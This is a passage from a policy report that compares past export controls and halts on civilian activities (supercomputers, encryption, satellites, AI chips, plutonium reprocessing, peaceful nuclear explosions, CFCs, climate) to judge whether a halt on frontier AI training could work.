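The evidence for the 1996 increase was weak. The decision relied heavily on a Stanford University study that called computers up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable and expected the same of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for these claims. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the foreign market. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two of these had sold nothing to the restricted countries, and Japan had controls of its own. GAO's related testimony, *Export Controls*, reports that American manufacturers had lost no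 sales to foreign competitors in those countries.

By 2000 the officials had a much stronger case. Engineers were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) therefore judged the system ineffective. Clusters were not perfect substitutes for single machines. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said they were harder to run than to build, but people in China and India knew how to build them.

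The evidence for raising the computer export limit in 2002 was again weak. The increase followed a letter from the computer industry's export lobby. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would soon sell servers near the new limit, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found only one that was making them. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, because the industry had made its case informally. Defence officials recalled industry representatives telling them that China was the important long-term market. The State Department replied that clusters of linked computers had already made control impossible, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

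The government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without first consulting its Wassenaar partners. The partners put the same figure on the shared list that December, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

The controls did leak, but officials twice loosened them before they had good evidence of a leak. The leak also had a commercial cause, because companies sold everybody the fast processors that made clusters possible. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had needed a licence in 1992. Civilian demand produced lobbying for looser rules and also made parts so widely available that the rules were hard to enforce.

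### Encryption, from 40 bits to no limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export products with keys of up to 40 bits, with some exceptions for banks and foreign subsidiaries. In January 1997 a codebreaker found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Finding a 56-bit key with the same equipment would have taken up to 26 years.

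The FBI and the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading the messages of criminals and foreign governments. American law did not limit encryption at home, but the export rules weakened it there too. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the cryptographers Diffie and Landau (2000) explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Diffie and Landau worked at the time for Sun Microsystems, which had an obvious interest in looser rules.

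The government retreated in four steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out:

- **Late 1996.** Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. Key recovery leaves a spare key with a third party, from whom the police can get it with legal authority.
- **1998.** Companies no longer had to make that promise for 56-bit products. Banks, insurers, health organisations and some online shops abroad could buy stronger ones.
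- **January 2000.** After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government buyers everywhere except seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.
- **October 2000.** Sales to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, became easier still, and government buyers there no longer faced separate rules.

Software companies and online retailers wanted strong encryption because customers would not type a credit card number into a website they distrusted. A study by the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that keeping the controls would cost between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The range is so wide, and includes so many indirect effects, that the estimate is more useful as evidence of lobbying against the controls than as a measure of the losses they caused. Privacy groups also opposed the controls, and in May 1999 a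 federal appeals court held that the rules unlawfully restricted free speech.

Foreign substitutes for American encryption were far easier to find than foreign supercomputers. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In 2000, the official in charge of American encryption exports said that the United States would loosen its rules again if the European Union loosened its own, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*.

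Even so, the controls still had some effect. Officials conceded that strong encryption products existed but said few people used them. Diffie and Landau agreed that encryption protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications in 2000, partly for technical reasons. The export rules had also helped keep encryption out of the ordinary software most people used. The government gave up the controls anyway because online commerce had made them too expensive.

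### Satellites and the munitions list

Satellite rules moved in the opposite direction. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. Two of them, Hughes and Loral, faced accusations that their engineers had passed on missile technology while helping to investigate failed launches. The House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate in 1998, and Congress then moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

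When officials review exports of dual-use goods, they weigh the military risk against the chance that the buyer will turn to a foreign supplier. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law on arms exports does not require them to consider foreign supply. Even if an American satellite maker proved that a French company would fill the order instead, the arms export law would not require officials to take that into account.

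Thales Alenia Space, a French company, took some of those orders by building satellites without controlled American parts. China launched one for a Chinese operator in 2007. In 2008 *The Economist* reported that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83% before the change to 50%. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, later estimated that the rules had cost them $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

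It is uncertain how much of this the export rules caused. The telecommunications boom ended soon after 1999, and many satellite orders were lost as a result. European manufacturers were also growing stronger and would probably have won more business anyway. The association's estimate depends on guessing what American companies would have sold under the old rules, and the association was lobbying to bring those rules back.

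The Defense and State departments concluded in 2012 that most communications satellites could safely return to the dual-use list. Congress allowed the move in January 2013, and new rules took effect in 2014, although the ban on exports to China remained. The strict rules had lasted 15 years despite competent foreign suppliers. To loosen them, satellite makers had to persuade Congress to change a law it had passed after a scandal about China, whereas computer makers had only needed a president to change a numerical limit.

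### AI chips from 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Officials mainly cited China's military modernisation, including work on nuclear weapons, and its surveillance of its own population. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to later rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as an effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier models with both "military and civilian purposes". If so, part of the aim was to hold back a rival's civilian industry, which older export-control regimes at least claimed to leave alone.

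No export-control regime had agreed to the chip restrictions. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so there was little chance of adding the chips to its control list. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment that chip factories need, adopted some of the restrictions in 2023, according to *Double-edged tech*, a briefing by the European think tank CFG.

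Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making weaker ones for China, which preserved some of its sales. It could do this because each rule specified exactly what it could still sell. The 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold a version with slower connections. Officials rewrote the formula in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit below the new limit.

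In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. It let close allies buy AI chips freely, blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set quotas for everyone else. Officials wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest data centres in America and allied states. Nvidia and other technology companies objected that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Governments facing quotas disliked it too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

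### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Officials argued that selling second-rate American chips would keep Chinese programmers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

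In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. By the government's measure, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration arranged to collect the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States from Taiwan. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump for direct sales to China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. Huang argued that American companies selling abroad would help hold back their Chinese competitors.

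A revenue share gives the government a small commercial interest in approving sales that it restricted on security grounds. Ordinarily, only the company loses money when officials refuse a licence, but under this arrangement the Treasury loses some too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. It does not connect the pressure with the revenue.

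Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). This time the obstacle was largely in Beijing. China was approving imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

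Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter. By mid-November the shipments had stopped and the company no longer included such sales in its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Governments do not always take the commercial benefit. China allowed its technology companies to import fewer H200 chips than they wanted, accepting less computing power in the short run to protect its own chip makers and depend less on the United States. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market.

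### Smuggling, renting and the 2026 rule

Some buyers evaded the controls by smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s.

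Some Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them over the internet instead, which was lawful if the chips were in another country. According to TechSpot, Megaspeed International filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, found another gap in the controls. Chinese factories struggled to make advanced chips in quantity, so an intermediary ordered parts for it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei obtained more than two million parts before TSMC stopped the deliveries. Koonin argues that countries get round export controls by routing goods through third countries and by developing their own, and China has done both.

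A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, to get a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 H200s. Running at a typical 40% of their top speed, they would take around five and a half weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling for training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

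Commercial interests still won exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or videos to customers, because officials see no comparable security threat in them. It also exempts American-owned data centres in the five countries from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports, and it formally abolishes the diffusion rule, which nobody ever enforced.

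The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than the Commerce Department, which both promotes and controls American exports. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, takes this as a sign that the White House forced Commerce to publish the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action for months.

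### Why did some controls last longer?

Controls generally held better where suppliers were few and foreign substitutes poor. Anyone with an internet connection could download strong encryption, and the United States gave up most of its limits within about four years of first easing them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Satellites are the exception, because Congress kept strict rules for 15 years even as buyers turned to European companies.

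AI chips are the weakest example for the argument that governments relax export controls only after the controls stop working. Smuggling and renting had weakened the limits by 2025, but Chinese companies still wanted chips they could not easily get. When the American and Chinese governments allowed sales, these companies bought $2.4 billion of the chips in one quarter. American officials let Nvidia sell because they thought the sales would help American companies and keep China dependent on American technology. Some of that reasoning was strategic, but Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales.

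Lobbying did not always succeed. The November 2026 rule tightened the controls against the wishes of the industry's most valuable company, while AI investment was driving much of American economic growth. A government can evidently override a very large commercial interest when it sees a rival country gaining from the trade.

A halt would not offer that motive. Countries impose export controls to slow other countries while continuing to develop the technology themselves. American companies built faster computers throughout the 1990s, and Nvidia sells chips at home that it may not sell to China. Encryption is a partial exception. Exporters were reluctant to make two versions, so the controls weakened the domestic product too, which was one reason American companies and privacy groups fought the rules so hard. Chip licences might help to enforce a halt, but officials adopted them to keep American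 developers ahead, and a halt would require those developers to stop as well.

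## Have governments ever stopped a profitable civilian activity?

Governments have rarely asked a profitable industry to give up an activity at home. The nearest precedent for a halt on frontier training is the American decision in the 1970s to stop companies from recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel. Like an AI halt, it let the existing product, uranium-burning reactors, stay in service but blocked the next one, reactors that burn plutonium.

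### The plant at Barnwell

The American government had planned on reprocessing for 20 years. Officials expected uranium to run short, and plutonium could replace it, especially in breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. From 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission urged private companies to enter the business.

Private companies had little success reprocessing nuclear fuel in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). A plant in New York state closed for upgrades in 1972 and never reopened, and General Electric gave up on one in Illinois the same year. That left a much larger plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which Allied-General Nuclear Services began building in 1971. In a later lawsuit, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, Judge Yannello accepted for the purposes of the case that officials had induced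 the company to invest and had even suggested partners for the venture.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used reprocessed plutonium, changed the US government's mind about reprocessing. By 1976 French and West German companies were negotiating to sell the technology to Pakistan and Brazil. Jimmy Carter, then running for president, promised that September to stop the Barnwell reprocessing plant until it was needed and safe, according to an essay published by PBS. President Gerald Ford announced his own policy in late October, five days before the election.

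Ford (1976) concluded in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that avoiding the spread of nuclear weapons "must take precedence over economic interests". He delayed commercial reprocessing at home and asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years. Countries that went without such plants would get a reliable supply of reactor fuel. Ford admitted that the United States, which by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, could not control the technology alone.

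After winning the presidency, Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in April 1977. He argued in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977) that nuclear power would remain economic without it, in which case the country was giving up very little.

The decision was easy to enforce because Barnwell was the only large plant near completion and it could not lawfully open without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended the licensing proceedings in December 1977, after the White House told it that doing so would help the president's policy.

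Barnwell's owners lost the most, and they recovered nothing when they sued for $500 million in 1983. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) argues that the owners had built at their own risk, because the law had always let the commission refuse a licence on security grounds. An AI company might have a better claim, since American law requires no licence to train a model. But the appeals court also held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and a government could make the same argument against an AI company.

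### Why Japan, Britain and France refused to follow

Carter wanted other countries to show the same restraint. Japan had just finished a small reprocessing plant at Tokai and needed American consent to use it on fuel from the United States. Japan imported about three-quarters of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, and American officials had urged it in the late 1960s to build the plant. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called Tokai a "life and death issue".

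American and Japanese experts examined 14 ways of running the Japanese reprocessing plant, including some that would never produce pure plutonium. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) estimated in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that the plausible changes would cost between $15 million and $400 million, and warned that none of the 14 options would reliably prevent diversion.

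Carter gave way in September 1977 and let Japan run Tokai as designed on up to 99 tonnes of American fuel, in return for Japan putting off large-scale use of plutonium. Spent fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, so the deal let Japan separate roughly 100 significant quantities. American officials then had to explain why Tokai could open when Barnwell, an American plant, could not. Smith and colleagues suggested pointing out that Barnwell was more than six times as large and that American reactor research did not depend on it.

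Washington had less influence over Britain and France. *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), an interagency paper for Carter's Policy Review Committee, reports that both countries regarded reprocessing other countries' fuel as a major commercial interest. Japan had agreed to pay 27% of the cost of building their new plants. The United States could have blocked Japan's fuel shipments to Europe, but this would have punished a cooperative ally and left most European reprocessing unaffected.

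France and West Germany did accept a narrower limit. They stopped offering new reprocessing plants for export, and France cancelled the one it had promised Pakistan. Both were much more willing to give up a few foreign sales than their own energy programmes.

Carter also proposed an international study of safer ways to fuel reactors, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. It involved 66 countries, and its working groups met 134 times between 1977 and 1979, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. The participants agreed at the outset that it was not a negotiation and that the results would not bind anyone.

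The study's 1980 report included findings that supported each side. Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, told the American regulator that countries could realistically dispose of spent fuel without reprocessing it, and that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little at best. But the participants also thought that breeder reactors might eventually become economic, and they recognised that some countries wanted plutonium for energy independence. Britain, France and Japan all continued reprocessing.

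### After the ban

President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981 and left reprocessing to private companies (Reagan Library, 1981), but the Barnwell plant never opened. That same month Allied, one of the plant's owners, halted the project as commercially impracticable, according to the Congressional Research Service. The owners never asked the regulator to reopen their application. They may have feared that a later president would stop the plant again, but its commercial prospects were poor anyway.

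The expected uranium shortage had not occurred. Participants in the fuel-cycle study expected the non-communist countries to have between 850 and 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the whole world had about 350. With so few reactors, uranium stayed cheap. According to *Von Hippel on the Costs and Benefits of Reprocessing*, French and Japanese analyses both found that storing spent fuel costs less than reprocessing it. Both countries remained committed to reprocessing anyway. Countries have accumulated about 250 tons of separated civilian plutonium, or more than 30,000 significant quantities.

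Spurgeon Keeny, a senior official in Carter's arms control agency, believed that two decades of experience had shown Carter's decision was wise (Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*). He was not a neutral judge, but the costs support his view.

The formal ban lasted five years, and the United States has had no commercial reprocessing since. France still reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026). American policy may now be changing. In July, *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* (Natter, 2026) reported that five states had signed non-binding agreements to host nuclear sites that would include reprocessing.

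The American halt lasted because the business it stopped turned out to be worth little. Governments abroad still expected plutonium to be valuable, so hardly any followed the American example. A country that halted frontier training on its own would be setting an example for governments that expect far more from AI than Japan did from Tokai.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Governments also gave up civilian uses of nuclear explosives. In the late 1950s American scientists proposed using them to dig harbours and canals, and later to release natural gas from rock. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits of such explosions at a low price.

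Civilian nuclear explosions had disappointing benefits. The United States carried out 27 tests and ended its programme in 1977. Some tests released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility wanted to sell it. Colorado, where two of the gas tests took place, amended its constitution in 1974 to require a public vote before any further nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union persisted for longer, setting off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988 to seal burning gas wells, create underground storage and map rock formations.

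Inspectors could not separate civilian nuclear explosives from military ones, because an explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. Peaceful explosions could also provide data for weapons designers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of weapons tests, and a second treaty in 1976 stopped either side from using peaceful explosions to get round the limit. The White House's *Treaty on Underground Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* (1976) limits a single explosion to 150 kilotons and a group to 1,500.

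The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and prohibited all nuclear explosions. China wanted an exception for peaceful ones, but settled for a clause that lets members reconsider this later. The treaty has not entered into force, yet no country has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since 1988. Seismometers would probably detect any explosion large enough to be useful.

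The 1996 agreement to ban peaceful nuclear explosions is the clearest case of governments giving up a promised civilian benefit because it could not be separated from a weapon. By then, however, few people still believed in the benefit, and drilling rigs and ordinary explosives could do most of the same jobs.

### How the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a commercial success. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and to clean circuit boards. In the 1980s the industry's American lobby group valued the goods and services that relied on CFCs at $28 billion a year, and the equipment that needed them at $135 billion.

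The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

**The schedule.** The protocol limits what each member produces and what it consumes. It defines consumption as

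production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol required richer members to hold their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve them by 1999. In 1990 members agreed to end CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The original negotiators did not have to prove that the world could do without CFCs, because members could tighten the schedule as substitutes improved.

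Under the Montreal Protocol, a government could ask the other members to let it keep a use of an ozone-depleting chemical that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, if no feasible alternative existed. A panel of technical experts reviewed each request. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, and American patients could buy some that contained CFCs until 2013. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, had a similar exemption. Some American strawberry growers used the pesticide until 2016, 11 years after the official deadline.

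Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A factory owner who moved production to a country outside the treaty would therefore have lost the largest markets.

China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They expected hundreds of millions of households to buy their first refrigerator and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

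Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade each year, and scientists sample the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Air sampling can reveal cheating on CFCs even if a government reports nothing, but it can't detect the training of an AI model.

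Every UN member state has now joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances that the protocol originally controlled.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop if credible evidence showed that they were harmful, but it spent years opposing regulation and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it supported international limits. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Eleven days later a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs.

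Both the evidence about CFCs and DuPont's commercial interests had changed. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The substitutes cost more, so customers would switch only if governments banned CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported an international ban partly for this reason.

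A company like OpenAI would find it much harder to switch to supporting a halt, because most of its income comes from its models and a halt would forbid the new models that would replace them.

### Why acting alone already paid

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett discusses 1988 estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only American costs and benefits.

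| Who limits CFCs | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the protocol's members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin-cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so its size depends heavily on how much one values future lives. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone 65-fold, the United States would have broken even.

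The government therefore had no reason to wait for other countries to cut first, but it still had good reason to want a treaty, which would add $2.2 trillion in benefits at no further cost to the United States. Barrett emphasises the trade limits because they made staying out unattractive once enough countries had joined. For many smaller countries, the trade limits and the fund probably mattered more than the health benefits to their own people.

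A training halt may not have this advantage. If one country stopped while a rival continued, the rival could still build the dangerous model, and the first country might give up the civilian value of better AI without becoming much safer.

### The climate comparison

Climate agreements show what happens when restraint is expensive. When governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and the substitutes were costly or incomplete. The protocol required richer countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012, but set no limits for China or India. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it had no trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

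Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later studies put the damage from climate change much higher, but most of that damage falls outside the country that pays to prevent it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own emissions target. The United States has left that agreement twice. The world emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

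Koonin uses this record as a warning about AI. He observes that cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups, while the benefits are spread thinly and shared with countries that do nothing. He expects restraining AI to be harder still, because a country that holds back also risks falling behind militarily. His general rule is that nations comply with agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

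The Montreal Protocol, which Koonin leaves out, fits that rule well. Governments complied because the substitutes were affordable, and the fund made them cheaper for poorer countries. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether an AI halt would fail, because that depends on how much the halt costs and how much danger the parties think it removes.

The comparison with climate is also imperfect. Emissions come from billions of vehicles, buildings and farms, while only a few companies train frontier models. A country that cuts emissions has to replace machinery it already uses, but a training halt could leave existing AI services running. And governments that believed an AI catastrophe could kill their own citizens within a few years would have a stronger selfish reason to act than they have had on climate.

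One difference between cutting emissions and halting AI favours Koonin's side. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since 1997, which has lowered the cost of cutting emissions. During an AI halt, nothing comparable would replace the missing models, and the gap between what customers had and what they could have had might widen each year.

Koonin also contrasts AI with nuclear restraint, which he describes as giving up a weapons programme that most states would hardly miss. That is true of the bomb, but Carter asked Japan to give up a civilian energy technology, and Japan refused.

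### When has stopping worked?

| Activity | Value at the time | Main losers | Substitutes | How others could check | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reprocessing | High hopes, little profit | Barnwell's owners | Fresh uranium | Licensing of a few large plants | Five years by order; no commercial plant since |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Mostly hopes | Nuclear laboratories and their engineers | Drilling and ordinary explosives | Seismometers | Since 1988 |
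| CFCs | $28 billion a year in dependent US goods and services | CFC makers and users | Affordable and improving | National reports and air samples | Since 1989, with tighter limits |
| Fossil fuels | Most of the world's energy | Fuel producers and users | Costly at first, still incomplete | National reports and satellites | Never stopped |

The most consistent difference between government halts that succeeded and those that failed is whether customers had good substitutes. Customers still had electricity after Barnwell closed and refrigerators after CFCs were phased out. During an AI halt, existing models would be the obvious substitute, but only for customers who do not need better ones.

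Stopping was also easier when a government stood to gain from it regardless of what other countries did. The United States was in that position with CFCs, but Japan was not with plutonium. The Montreal Protocol's members used trade limits and money to persuade countries that had less to gain. To do the same, Carter had only a partial veto over fuel and an offer of uranium from a supplier that many countries no longer trusted.

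CFC production and American nuclear fuel reprocessing were easier to stop because few companies were involved. Officials could negotiate with the CFC makers and could stop reprocessing by withholding a licence. Frontier AI training also involves few companies, so in this respect it is more like these cases than like fossil fuels.

Commercial whaling is a useful check on these conditions. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend it starting with the 1985–86 season. By then, vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced most whale products, and most countries had already stopped hunting. Those that still valued the industry resisted. Norway objected and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume its own.

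The Montreal Protocol is the only case in which many governments ended a large, profitable activity, and it had nearly every advantage: affordable substitutes, few producers, a clear benefit to the largest economy, trade penalties and a fund. One success isn't enough to determine which of these were essential, or whether an agreement without two or three of them would have survived.

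## Does civilian value itself block agreements, or the difficulty of inspecting what is dual-use?

Koonin thinks agreements to show restraint fail when they require countries to sacrifice too much. Vaynman and Volpe attribute failure more to the difficulty of inspection. They argue that a valuable civilian industry prevents arms control when inspectors would have to examine it closely to catch cheating, and would learn too much else in the process.

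If economic cost is the obstacle to an AI halt, negotiators could make the halt shorter or compensate the countries that lose most. If inspection is the obstacle, neither would help much, and they should look for ways to check compliance without exposing other secrets.

### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Under an arms control agreement, each side has to reveal enough for the other to catch violations, but not so much that a rival learns how to attack it or copy its products. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

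Distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, determines how much inspection an agreement needs. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether makers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it differently, and how long it takes to convert the civilian version. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. If distinguishability is low, spies and satellites may not be enough, and inspectors have to go inside.

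Even with access to factories, inspectors may struggle to tell military from civilian production. After the First World War, Germany had to admit Allied inspectors to its factories, but many of the machines could make both weapons and civilian goods. According to the online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe, one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

Integration, meaning how widely a technology is used, determines how much inspectors might learn beyond what they came to check. Inspectors checking that a commercial drone factory isn't making armed drones might also learn about the country's other military drones, how many more it could build in a war, and how a company designs its power systems. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets.

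Combining the two features gives four predictions.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | **Permissive zone.** Best prospects, with few limits on how states check compliance. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | **Detection problem.** Agreement is possible if states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear technology |
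| **High integration** | **Disclosure problem.** Agreement is possible if states check from outside or restrict what inspectors see. Example: warships | **Dead zone.** Inspections are necessary but reveal too much, so most agreements fail. Example: cyber weapons |

These predictions hold everything else constant. A government may still reject an agreement that is easy to check because it wants the weapon.

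### A test on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since the Industrial Revolution. They started from existing lists of technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice, for a total of 29 episodes.

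For each episode they wrote a case study and scored distinguishability and integration as high or low. They then recorded whether states reached an agreement, how the states checked compliance, and whether worries about detection or secrecy shaped the talks.

| Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Detection problem | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rifles, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
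| Disclosure problem | 16 | Agreements in all 16, though in three cases only ones that victors imposed on defeated countries |
| Dead zone | 5 | An agreement on biological weapons, without inspectors; no new ones on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones or space weapons since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This tally somewhat overstates the support, because many of the agreements are narrow, such as the ban on blinding lasers, and some of the grading is generous. For example, they count the absence of an agreement on ordinary cars and trucks as strong support, although their appendix records no attempt to limit these vehicles. They count the absence of an agreement on early rifles as neutral, because armies had little use for those rifles.

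Technologies that changed over time are better evidence. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile sites, because both used the same rockets and similar launch pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while civilian rockets still took off from large, well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

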